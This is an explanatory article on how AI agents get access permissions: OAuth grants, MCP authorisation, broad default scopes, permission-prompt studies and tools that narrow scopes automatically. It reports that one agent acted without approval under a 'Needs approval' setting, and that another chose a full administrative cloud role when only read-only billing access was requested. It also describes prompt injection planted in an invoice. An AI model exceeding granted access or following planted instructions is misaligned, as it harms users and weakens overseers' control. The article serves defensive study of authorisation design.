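# Access permissions for tool-using AI agents: default scopes, data held by other organisations, and revocation

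## What does it mean to give an AI agent access?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. A tool is an operation outside the model that the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. Most useful tools involve somebody's data or accounts, so an agent can do little until a person or an organisation gives it access. Access permissions specify which data the agent may reach and what it may do with that data.

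For decades, operating systems and web services have controlled what programs may access, and AI agents mostly use the same accounts, keys and tokens. Engineers designed these controls for programs whose steps a developer had written in advance. Most of the difficulties with agents' access arise because an agent chooses its steps while it works.

### One task and its parties

A finance manager might ask an assistant to draft a quarterly report from records in the company's cloud drive, have a second agent review the draft, and send the result to an outside auditor. Zhou and Zhang (2026) work through a very similar task in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research.

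The manager is the user. Her company is the deployer, the organisation that configures the agent and provides its credentials. The assistant is the agent. It delegates part of its work and authority to the reviewer, which is a sub-agent. The firm that runs the cloud drive is a data holder because its service stores the data the agent requests. The auditor needs no access but receives whatever the assistant releases.

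*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, arranges the parties involved in layers, with the user on top as the source of legitimate authority. These layers can conflict. A deployer's policy may forbid what a user asks for, or a deployer may connect tools that a particular user has no right to use.

The task also crosses a boundary when the assistant reads the records, when it passes the draft to the reviewer, and when it mails the draft out of the company. Sending the figures to a hosted analysis service on the way would cross a fourth. Zhou and Zhang argue that each crossing needs its own decision, because permission to read a document does not include permission to transmit it.

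People often confuse authentication with authorisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting access to certain information. Even when the drive has established beyond doubt that a request comes from the company's assistant, it still has to check whether the assistant may open the payroll folder for this manager and this report.

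### How an OAuth grant works

OAuth is the standard for letting one application use a person's account at another service without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing the password. The application has to store it, typically in readable form. The application also gets far wider access than it needs, and the owner cannot limit what it can reach or for how long. To shut out one application, the owner must change the password, which shuts out all the others. A break-in at any one application exposes everything the password protects.

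OAuth uses a token instead of a password, a string that represents a stated scope and lifetime. A scope is a named permission, such as "read files". The usual sequence for the assistant and the cloud drive is as follows.

1. The assistant's application sends the manager's browser to the drive's authorisation server, the machine that issues tokens, with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The authorisation server checks who the manager is and shows her a consent screen that names the application and the scopes. She types her password only here, so the assistant never receives it.
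3. She approves. The server sends her browser back to the application with an authorisation code.
4. The application sends the code directly to the authorisation server and receives an access token, often together with a refresh token.
5. With each request for a file, the application presents the access token. The drive checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then serves the file.
6. Once the access token expires, the drive refuses it. The application sends the refresh token to the authorisation server, never to the drive's file service, and gets a new access token with the same scopes or narrower ones.

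The manager takes part only in the second and third steps. Machines handle everything afterwards, and the refresh token can let them continue long after she has gone home, for a period that varies by service. Sending the report requires another scope, "send mail", and a second grant if another firm runs the mail. OAuth also has a variant for jobs that run without a user present, in which the application obtains a token in its own name, using access the company arranged beforehand.

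A scope leaves out much of what the manager meant. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a permission to read files does not specify the purpose, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients or that access should stop when the task does. Zhou and Zhang use the mail step to describe how a restriction can be lost as a result, even when every component follows its own rules. A user permits one summary to go to one named person, and the system correctly records this as a policy, but it then requests a credential that allows sending mail in general. The mail service accepts this credential as valid and would deliver the summary, or anything else, to any address.

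### API keys and borrowed logins

Many agents use a static API key instead of OAuth. The key is a secret string that a service issues once and typically accepts until somebody replaces it. If the company pasted a drive key into the assistant's configuration, anyone who stole the key could use it, and the drive could not distinguish the thief's requests from the assistant's. The drive would also have no record of which employee had asked for what. Anyone who steals an ordinary OAuth access token can use it too, but the token usually expires soon, is limited to specific scopes, and can be traced to a grant that a particular person made to a particular application.

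An agent can also run without its own credential. If the manager starts it on her laptop, or in a browser where she is already logged in, it acts through her session. It can open any file she can, including payroll, and its requests look like hers to the drive. This has much of what Hardt objected to in password sharing, especially the breadth of access, even though she hasn't shared her password. Products differ in which arrangement they use by default and in how much access they give.

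### Finding and calling tools

A credential gives the assistant access to the drive, but the assistant still has to find out what it can do there. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by servers. The project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the 28 July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

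Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, its clients and servers. The host is the application the manager uses, and it connects to the model. It opens one client for each server, so the assistant would have one client for the drive server and another for the mail server.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it expects. The model reads the list, picks a tool and fills in the inputs. For example, it might pick a file-reading tool and enter the name of a ledger. The client passes the call to the server, which carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result before choosing its next step. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without the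 user selecting each one. A server may limit the list to tools that the caller's scopes permit, but it does not have to, so the agent may not be allowed to use every tool listed.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation optional. For servers that clients reach over the web, its *Authorization* specification (2026) builds on OAuth. The server refuses the client's first request, which carries no token, and replies with the location of the authorisation server and, ideally, the scope the client needs. If the reply doesn't include a scope, the client should request every scope the server advertises, which is meant to be a minimal list. The client then takes the user through consent and specifies which MCP server the token is for. That server must reject any token issued for use elsewhere.

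Suppose the assistant began with permission to read files and now needs to save its draft. The server should respond with a second kind of refusal, which specifies the missing scope. The client should then request a new token that covers both the scopes it requested before and the missing one. This keeps the assistant from losing access halfway through its work, but it also broadens that access as the task goes on, unless the client later asks for less.

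Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate directly with the host should skip this flow and read their credentials from the local environment. In practice, these are often an API key in a settings file.

A request can be checked at several points, each with different information available. The host holds the whole conversation, so it can show the manager a permission prompt with the message and the address on it. Model Context Protocol recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, but it leaves the way of asking to the host's developer. A company can also place a gateway between client and server. Since July 2026, the request's header includes the tool's name, so a gateway can easily read it and block, for instance, all sending of mail. The recipient's address is in the request's body, and a gateway that reads only headers will miss it unless the server's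 developer has marked that input for copying into a header. The server must apply its own access controls, and the drive behind it can check each request against the file's permissions. The drive doesn't have the conversation, however, so it can't take the reason for the request into account.

Each of these is an enforcement point, a place outside the model where software checks a request and allows or refuses it. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's choice of a tool as an input to the authorisation decision, not the decision itself, because they consider language models unreliable holders of authority even when nobody has tampered with them.

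### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard advice on how much access to give also goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder, whose principle of least privilege says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. In the example, the assistant should be able to read this quarter's records but not the rest of the drive. The reviewer needs the draft and perhaps the records behind its figures, but not the mail account. Permission to send mail should cover only one message to the auditor. All of this access should end once the report has been sent.

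Narrow access limits the damage a program can do, but a program can still misuse access it legitimately holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

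Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from both the operators and the user, but no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. His solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a filename, and a user with no right to use the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

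The assistant can also become a confused deputy, though here an outsider uses the user's rights, whereas in Hardy's case the user used the compiler's. Suppose that a supplier's invoice in the cloud drive contains a line asking for a copy of the report to go to a second address. This is prompt injection, the planting of text in material that an agent reads so that the model takes it for an instruction. Surapani and colleagues class it as a way round authorisation, because the outsider has no access to the company's mail but gets the use of the manager's. A capability that allowed the assistant to mail only the auditor would stop this message. It would do less if the assistant also had a general right to send mail, since the model would still choose which right to use.

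### Why agents strain the model

Hardt illustrates OAuth with a printing service that fetches a user's photographs. The user can judge the request on the consent screen because she knows what a printing service does with photographs. The finance manager doesn't know what the assistant will do with the access she grants, because it has not yet chosen a plan. Often it cannot choose one until it has searched the drive for the records. A narrow grant may stall the work during that search, while a wide one covers files that the report doesn't need. The assistant can ease the problem by requesting further scopes as it works, but this adds more consent screens.

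The task alone also does not determine what access is necessary. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for producing a report. In one, the agent processes approved records locally; in the other, it retrieves a broader set of data and sends it to a hosted analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, so removing unused permissions would not change it, yet the first plan produces an adequate report with less disclosure. They therefore apply least privilege earlier, when the agent chooses a plan. If A(π) is the set of permissions that a plan π requires and G is the set that the agent already holds, the agent should look for a plan that meets the user's standard of quality and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that it requires no new permissions. The agent should ask for more access, offer a reduced result or go back to the user with a question only if it finds no such plan. When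 one plan needs sensitive files on the company's own machines and another discloses less sensitive data to an outsider, which is worse depends on the company's policy.

An agent also reads text while it works, and some of that text should influence what it does. A staff directory that lists the auditor's address helps the assistant do what the manager permitted, but a request in a supplier's invoice to add another recipient goes beyond what she permitted. Zhou and Zhang propose that systems distinguish between the two by recording where each piece of information came from and which decisions its source may affect. An ordinary OAuth token doesn't contain this record, so the mail service receives the same token and the same kind of request whether the agent is acting on the manager's words or the supplier's.

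Tabata (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that agents do not need a new model of authorisation, because companies have handled delegated and long-running background work for many years and MCP mainly requires them to apply established practice consistently. This seems right about tracking which server issued which token to which application, where the July revision made most of its changes to authorisation. It is less persuasive about agents choosing their own steps, or about text planted to influence them. A conventional background job runs the steps its author wrote, so whoever approves its access can find out beforehand what the job will do with it.

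## How much access do agents have by default?

An agent's default access is what it has when nobody changes the settings. It depends on the scopes on the agent's credential, the tools that are switched on, and the actions that run without a permission prompt. The data holder defines the scopes, and the software that links the agent to the service, called the connector, requests them. The product or the server determines which tools are on, and the product's settings determine which actions need a prompt. A user who sees frequent prompts may think her assistant is tightly restricted even though its credential would let it delete all her files.

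### The scopes a client requests

Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, if a server's first refusal doesn't specify a scope, the client requests every scope in the server's advertised list, `scopes_supported`. If that list is missing, the client should send its request without a scope. Under OAuth, the authorisation server can then apply its own default or reject the request.

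The client can't check whether the server's developer kept the list of scopes minimal. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, if the developer publishes every scope, the client requests them all and gets a token that covers all files, the whole database and the administrator's functions. Anyone who finds the token in a leaked log can use all of that access. Revoking the token interrupts every task that relies on it, and the records don't show which operation the user meant to permit.

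The guidance justifies the fallback by saying that a general-purpose client lacks the information about each service to choose among its scopes, so it requests them all and leaves the choice to the authorisation server and the user during consent. This justification is weak for the user, who sees the list before the agent has a plan. The same guidance also warns that people turn down consent screens that list too many scopes. The authorisation server is better placed to decide, because it may issue fewer scopes than the client requested and its operator may well know what each one allows.

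In the specification, step-up authorisation means adding a missing scope during a task. Each new request repeats the earlier scopes, so an assistant that reads files, then saves a draft and then shares a folder would end up with a token for all three. The client should retry the refused operation only a few times before treating the failure as permanent.

The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol made the server mostly responsible for preserving earlier permissions, and recommended that it list existing scopes together with new ones. The July 2026 version moved this work to the client, so the server no longer has to track which scopes each client has. The Agentic AI Foundation links the change to long tasks, which may need more privileges as new information becomes available. Neither version has a corresponding rule for removing a scope once the step that needed it is over.

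A step-up request can also cover more access than the current step needs. In the security guidance's "recommended approach", the server adds related scopes that are commonly used with the required one. An "extended approach" adds scopes that the client may need in the near future. Both save the user some consent screens by giving the agent access before it needs it. The client may also request `offline_access`, the scope used to obtain a refresh token, if the authorisation server supports it. The client's default therefore partly determines whether the agent can keep working after the user leaves, although the authorisation server makes the final decision.

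Local servers, which run on the user's own machine, usually have no scopes. They run with the same privileges as the client, so a server that a user installs to organise one folder may be able to read the rest of her disk. The guidance recommends that clients start local servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and let the user add folders or network access as needed. It requires only that clients offering one-click installation show the full command and get the user's approval before running it. A remote server without authentication serves any caller that can reach it.

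### What a code connector gets for a simple task

GitHub, the code-hosting service, publishes an MCP server that agents use to work with repositories, the folders where projects keep their code and records. If a developer asks an agent to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one private repository, the agent needs to read only that repository's issues.

The scopes in the server's source code are much wider, according to GitHub's descriptions of them. The `read:org` scope gives read-only access to an organisation's membership, teams and projects, but `repo` gives full control of private repositories. Portkey, which sells software for managing AI services, lists both scopes on its *GitHub MCP Server* page for a connector whose uses include triaging issues and writing daily summaries. An agent that only needs to read a list of bugs is therefore allowed to change code in every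 private repository the developer can change, unless her organisation restricts it.

Step-up authorization, which requests a scope only when a tool needs it, doesn't solve this. According to GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering*, a user who connects to the remote server through OAuth is asked to approve a missing scope when a tool needs it. The developer could therefore start without access to private repositories, but once the agent needed one, she would have to approve `repo`, which gives the same full control. She could avoid this by manually creating a fine-grained token with read-only access to one repository, but she would have to know that the option exists.

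Researchers who propose replacements for OAuth scopes make the same complaint about other services. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, contrasts a general permission to transfer money with the task of sending $100 to Bob. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes current agents as having access to either all of a service's functions or none. This is not true of every service, since GitHub has separate scopes for organisations and repositories, but it is close to how `repo` works within private repositories.

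### The tools that are switched on

GitHub's server groups its tools into sets. If the user doesn't specify any, GitHub applies a default selection, which its *Server configuration* lists as context, issues, pull requests (proposed changes to code), repositories and users. The developer's summary needs only the tools for reading issues. A read-only mode, off by default, removes every tool that can make changes, including any the user has requested by name.

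The credential can also shorten the tool list. A personal access token is a string that a user creates in her account settings and gives to a program. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that the server would hide tools that a classic token doesn't cover. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's own interface rejects calls that the token doesn't permit.

Read-only mode is a weaker limit than a read-only token, though the two look alike from inside the conversation. Read-only mode hides the write tools so the model can't call them through the server, but the token keeps its permissions. If the agent can also run commands on the developer's machine and finds the token there, it can write to the repository without using the server.

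Personal assistants that run on the user's machine often have a wider set of tools. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025, and three similar systems. These agents include core tools for basic computer work and can automate tasks across local files, shell commands, email, calendars and other accounts. Users extend them with skills, which are written descriptions of how to do a task. A skill can include its own programs, and marketplaces offered more than a million skills when the study appeared. The tools present at installation may therefore not show what the agent can do a month later.

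Pirch and colleagues found that operating these agents securely requires detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest capabilities. The study excludes coding agents such as Claude Code on the grounds that their developers control the tools and execution environment more tightly, so its results shouldn't be applied to them.

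### What runs without asking

Many products let users restrict an agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) analysed 21 production systems as of April 2026. Written policies, approval while the agent runs, and settings for its scope of access each appeared in 14 to 16 of them. The counts don't measure whether these controls are used by default.

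*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines how permission controls behave in five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers tested the agents in late May and early June 2026, using new accounts and clean environments. They connected the chatbots to a test Gmail account and gave the desktop agents a local folder. They asked the agents to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated each task in a fresh session under every available setting.

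| Agent | What the user could set | What the study observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval at the time of each action | Asked about every action that a permission covered, with no way to approve in advance |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Access to folders and actions such as deletion | Asked the user for permissions during the task |
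| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Prompts, or an automated reviewer for the whole session | Asked the user by default |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission policy for its remote browser | Opened Gmail without asking |

The Claude result is the most relevant to what a default means, because the user had chosen a setting whose name implied that Claude would ask for approval. The browser's log listed the draft request as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They found "Always allow" and "Blocked" settings, but none that would have made Claude ask.

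Michael and Roesner conclude that a language model was approving actions in the user's place, but the log shows only that something in the product had exempted the draft. A fixed rule that treats drafts as harmless would leave the same log entry, and a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the software around it. The exemption was also low-risk, because a draft stays in the user's mailbox until somebody sends it. Even so, the setting did not work as its name implied, and a user without the log open would have had trouble finding out why.

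ChatGPT's chat and agent modes had similar access but gave users different control over it. Chat mode asked the user before it used Gmail. In agent mode, the model controls a remote browser, and the researchers found no way for users to allow or deny its actions in advance or while it worked. The agent therefore had all the access of a logged-in session, with no approval step that the user controlled. OpenAI may still have applied its own checks. In chat mode, one of its safety checks blocked an email that imitated a prompt injection.

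*Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), published in the extended abstracts of the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, surveyed a wider set of 18 web agents and found related problems. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, these were coarse permissions, poor options for revocation, and a gap between the authorisation that users select during an interaction and the broader authorisation that takes effect in the system. For example, a user might approve an agent reading one message when the connection gives it access to her whole mailbox. The smaller study found the same kind of gap in its own walkthroughs, so a single badly designed product is an unlikely explanation. Both studies examined products at one point in time, and these products change often.

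### Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. It originally asked for permission before writing any file or running any Bash (command-line) command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative" and acknowledges that it kept developers from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers turned the checks off altogether with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option.

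The same post introduced auto mode earlier in 2026 as an optional research preview for the Team plan. In auto mode, a classifier model checks whether each tool call is safe or risky before it runs. The system allows safe calls and blocks risky ones, so the agent has to find another approach. Developers had to enable the mode themselves, and it was off by default in the desktop app.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic reversed this for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). New sessions would run in auto mode from 14 August unless a user or an administrator had set a different default. Customers on the Enterprise plan, and those using Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to change their default in the coming month.

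Under the new default, Claude Code still applies a user's standing rules before the classifier. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, since those would bypass the review. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic justified the change with tests in which auto mode matched or outperformed manual review.

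Making automated review the default tightened control for people who had been bypassing permission checks, except those who had pinned the bypass as their default and so kept it. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with checks bypassed. For developers who read each request carefully, the change loosened control by removing decisions they used to make.

In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic extended the change beyond programming, saying that auto mode would begin rolling out the following week as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations' default changed, but Anthropic gave no date. The announced default was close to an automated approval that Michael and Roesner had regarded as hidden in June.

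Codex had similar options in mid-2026 but a different default. In Michael and Roesner's walkthrough, it asked the user to approve actions unless she turned on Auto-review, which has a model approve or block them for her. She could turn Auto-review off at any time, but while on it covered every tool in the session, so she couldn't keep prompts for email and drop them for file edits. Codex also had a Full Access mode, which Anthropic's August post compares with Claude Code's bypass mode. According to the post, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before. On the latest dated evidence for each product, automated review is the default in Claude Code on most subscription plans and was optional in Codex as of early June.

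### Why defaults are broad

The best reason for a broad default is that the agent has no settled plan when the user grants access. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that maintains OAuth, finds fundamental mismatches between agents' tasks and the existing framework. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues) also describes conventional permission models as inadequate, but treats permissions themselves as indispensable. The lack of a settled plan is a good reason to let an agent obtain more access during a task, but a weaker reason to give it everything at the start, because MCP already provides a way to request access later.

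The second reason is that asking later interrupts somebody. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Those users chose the mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of developer who adopts it, but waiting for approvals clearly slows work. That is mainly a reason for a product to ask less often. A company can cut the number of prompts and still give the agent a narrow credential, which makes fewer prompts safer because it limits what an unreviewed action can do.

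In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's reviewer detected the mismatch and blocked the action, which Claude's own access apparently allowed. A credential that could grant only billing roles would have blocked the same mistake without relying on a person or model to notice it.

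Neither the user nor the agent's developer can fix coarse scopes set by the data holder. A connector that needs to read private issues through GitHub's OAuth scopes has to request `repo`, which also grants write access. The developer can hide the writing tools and have a model review each call, but both measures depend on the agent's software working properly, and neither limits what someone can do with a stolen token. GitHub already offers narrower permissions through fine-grained tokens, but the connector can use them only if the product and the user's organisation accept that kind of credential.

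## Can an agent's access be cut to what its task needs?

Even when a data holder offers narrow permissions, someone has to work out which ones a task needs. An administrator can do this by hand for a job that runs the same way every night. But agents receive new tasks in ordinary language all day, so researchers have tried to work out the permissions automatically, usually from the agent's plan or the wording of the request.

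Any method of limiting an agent's access can grant too much or too little. The excess is the set of permissions the agent receives but the task doesn't need, and the shortfall is the set the task needs but the agent doesn't receive. If a finance manager's AI assistant drafts a quarterly report and mails it to an auditor, an excess might expose the payroll files, while a shortfall might stop the assistant from opening the ledger and leave the manager without a report. A method can avoid any shortfall by granting everything, or any excess by granting nothing, so a low rate of one error is weak evidence for the method unless the other rate is also known.

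### Computing scopes from the agent's plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the calls the agent plans to make. It then uses ordinary code, rather than a language model, to find the OAuth scopes that cover those calls.

The code needs a table of which scopes authorise which methods, the individual operations that a service's interface offers. MiniScope takes this table from each service's public documentation and groups the methods by scope. If every method under one scope also falls under a second scope, MiniScope places the second above the first in a hierarchy and treats it as more sensitive. A scope's name is a poor guide to its place in this hierarchy. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events ranks above the general scope for reading events because it allows more methods. This example also shows a weakness in the ranking, which counts methods without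 measuring how much data each one reaches.

Many methods fall under several scopes. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods do. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can therefore give the agent more than it needs, so MiniScope chooses all the scopes together by solving an integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which each variable here is either 0 or 1:

minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ over all scopes v in V

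subject to Σ xᵥ ≥ 1 over all v for which subtree(v) ∩ Sᵢ ≠ ∅, for every Sᵢ in S

V contains the service's scopes, and xᵥ equals 1 if the solver selects scope v. Sᵢ contains the scopes that authorise the i-th planned call, and S is the collection of these sets for the whole plan. The subtree of v consists of v and every scope below it. The condition requires each call to be covered by at least one selected scope. Zhu and colleagues set cost(v) to the number of methods that v authorises, though developers can substitute another measure.

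Suppose the assistant plans to list the files in a folder, read a ledger and save a draft, and the drive offers four scopes with these invented sizes:

| Scope | Methods allowed | List | Read | Save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata (m) | 4, including renaming files | Yes | No | No |
| Read-only (r) | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Create (c) | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Full access (f) | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

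The solver minimises 4m + 10r + 6c + 30f, subject to m + r + f ≥ 1 for listing, r + f ≥ 1 for reading and c + f ≥ 1 for saving. It selects the read-only and create scopes, for a total of 16, because the read-only scope already covers listing. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would add the metadata scope, which would raise the total to 20 and let the assistant rename files.

The sum counts a method twice when two selected scopes both allow it. If read-only and create had three methods in common, together they would allow 13 methods, but the sum would still be 16. The solver would then select a full-access scope of 15 methods, even though it allows two methods that the narrower pair does not.

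MiniScope chooses scopes for each service separately, so for the mail account it would select the narrowest scope that allows sending. The assistant could not delete the manager's messages, but it could still mail anyone. It could also read the payroll files if the drive's read-only scope covers them. Zhu and colleagues accept this limit. They suggest an optional extension that could take the recipient from the plan and restrict the permission to that person. They leave it optional because users who have to approve every file and recipient might get tired and approve everything.

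Before the agent's calls run, the user can allow each new scope either once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the real credentials, gives the agent a session token and checks every call against the granted scopes. Permissions granted for a session expire when it ends.

### How well MiniScope performed

Lacking public data on what users ask agents to do, the researchers had a language model write requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They compared MiniScope with language models that were given the same plan and table of scopes and asked to choose the smallest sufficient set. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best set for 70–83% of requests, and two open models did so for 20–34%. The three proprietary models often chose too much access but rarely too little, except on Outlook's mail and calendar. The chosen scopes allowed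 on average 1.03 to 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope's, depending on the model and the kind of request.

These results favour MiniScope because they were measured against its own answer. They show that a solver handles this optimisation problem better than the models of 2025 did, but it can't check whether the plan was sensible. If the plan included an unnecessary call to the payroll folder, the solver would still provide permission for it.

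MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time, and requests involving several applications took 5.23 seconds instead of 4.91. With a model choosing the scopes, such requests took 20.5 seconds and cost about $0.063 more each. These timings don't include how long users take to answer permission prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, with no real participants, 18% to 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

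Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on commercial connectors, where it needed no plan because each product had a fixed list of tools. Six of the nine configurations they report requested more access than their tools required. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 methods when scopes allowing 32 would have been enough. It could modify and delete mail, although the product advertised only reading. The figures date from December 2025, and the products may have changed. The developers knew in advance which tools they were offering, so the unpredictability of agents cannot explain the excess access.

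### Predicting permissions from the request

A company may want to set an agent's access before the agent has made a plan. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests a system that issues a permission only if three sources agree:

- A role ceiling lists everything the user's department may ever use.
- A classifier reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. Riskier permissions require a higher estimate.
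- Policy rules remove dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending mail outside the company.

All of this happens before the agent starts, so the agent never receives the withheld credentials. For the quarterly report, the classifier should select permissions to read records and send external mail, but not others, such as permission to make web requests. The policy rule would then normally remove external mail, because an agent with both permissions could leak the database. Noyan exempts the finance department from this rule because, under the test company's policy, finance staff write to auditors and vendors. The exemption lets the manager's task go ahead but also removes the rule's protection from a task that could leak financial records.

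The dataset contains 600 synthetic requests from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with which of fifteen permissions it needs. Noyan trained the classifier, a small language model called RoBERTa-large, on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. He compared it with a simple method based on word frequencies and with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples.

| Classifier | Tasks with an excess permission | Tasks missing a needed permission |
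|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Haiku left fewer tasks without a permission they needed than RoBERTa-large did, but it gave unneeded access to nearly twice as many. Changing the thresholds for a single model produced the same trade-off. When Noyan required an estimate of at least 0.8 for every permission, RoBERTa-large's risk-weighted excess access fell by a third, but the share of tasks missing a needed permission rose to 27%.

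Before the experiments, Noyan had committed to enforcing the system in a company only if fewer than 10% of tasks were missing a permission and precision was at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged across permission types. No setting met both conditions.

The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access that an agent with all fifteen permissions would hold, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%, the study's headline figure. That figure also counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With both the ceiling and the classifier in place, 23% of the test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. The result is good evidence that a request's wording can separate one task's needs from another's within the same department, but it doesn't support running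 the system unattended, since nearly a quarter of tasks would fail or go back to a person. The classifier might also do worse in a new department, because the training and test requests came from the same six.

Other researchers match the meaning of a request to descriptions of the available permissions. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the authorisation server compare the agent's request with its task and issue a token only for the scopes that match. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses a text encoder, a model that turns texts into numbers so that software can compare their meanings. In tests on synthetic requests, its best version selected at most 10 of 3,176 tools in 17 milliseconds, and about 91% of the time the selection included every tool needed.

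Ten tools is a small fraction of the catalogue but could still be several more than the task needs, because a tool's closeness in meaning to a request doesn't reliably show that the task needs it. A request to summarise the quarter's costs is close in meaning to a tool that retrieves salaries, whether or not the summary needs them. The *CAPMAS* test also assumed that the encoder had learned every tool's description in advance, so a company would have to retrain it when its tools changed. Retraining took around 100 minutes in the test set-up.

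### Requesting the whole workflow's scopes at once

In *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, Jia and Peng (2026) propose that an agent request the scopes for all its steps together, so that users don't see a consent screen for each missing scope. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that maintains OAuth. The February 2026 version was set to expire on 14 August 2026.

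Under the draft, a server adds the required scopes to each tool's description. The agent goes through its planned steps, groups the scopes by authorisation server, and removes duplicates and any scope that a broader one already includes. For a workflow that reads a document, updates it and creates a calendar event, the agent requests only `drive.write` and `calendar.write` if write access to the drive includes read access. The finance manager would approve the drive and mail permissions on one screen if one firm ran both services, or two if different firms did. The assistant would be less likely to stop halfway because a permission was missing.

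She would also let the assistant send mail before it had drafted anything, and it could still read the records after the report had gone out. Jia and Peng recommend that the agent exchange its token for a narrower one after each step and revoke everything at the end. They also warn that users may approve a long list without understanding it, and suggest grouping the scopes by step. The draft reports no experiments on either error.

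Its format also can't offer a choice between scopes, because an agent must hold every scope that a tool's description lists. Services often allow such a choice. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined 23,852 methods across Google's interfaces and found that 46% of those with any scope accept more than one. A server's developer would have to pick one of these scopes in advance for every task, whereas MiniScope picks one based on the agent's other calls.

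### Asking the model to set its own limits

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan et al., 2026) tests whether a model can write its own permissions. Its benchmark, AuthBench, contains 120 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line. The model receives an instruction and the surrounding files, and writes a policy that sets which files the agent may read, write or execute. Human reviewers checked the reference permissions. Programs test whether the task still works under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

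*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models withheld access that a task needed while granting access that it did not. For example, a model setting limits for an assistant that drafts a quarterly report might open the whole finance folder but omit permission to save the draft. Telling the model to be stricter could narrow the folder access without adding the missing permission.

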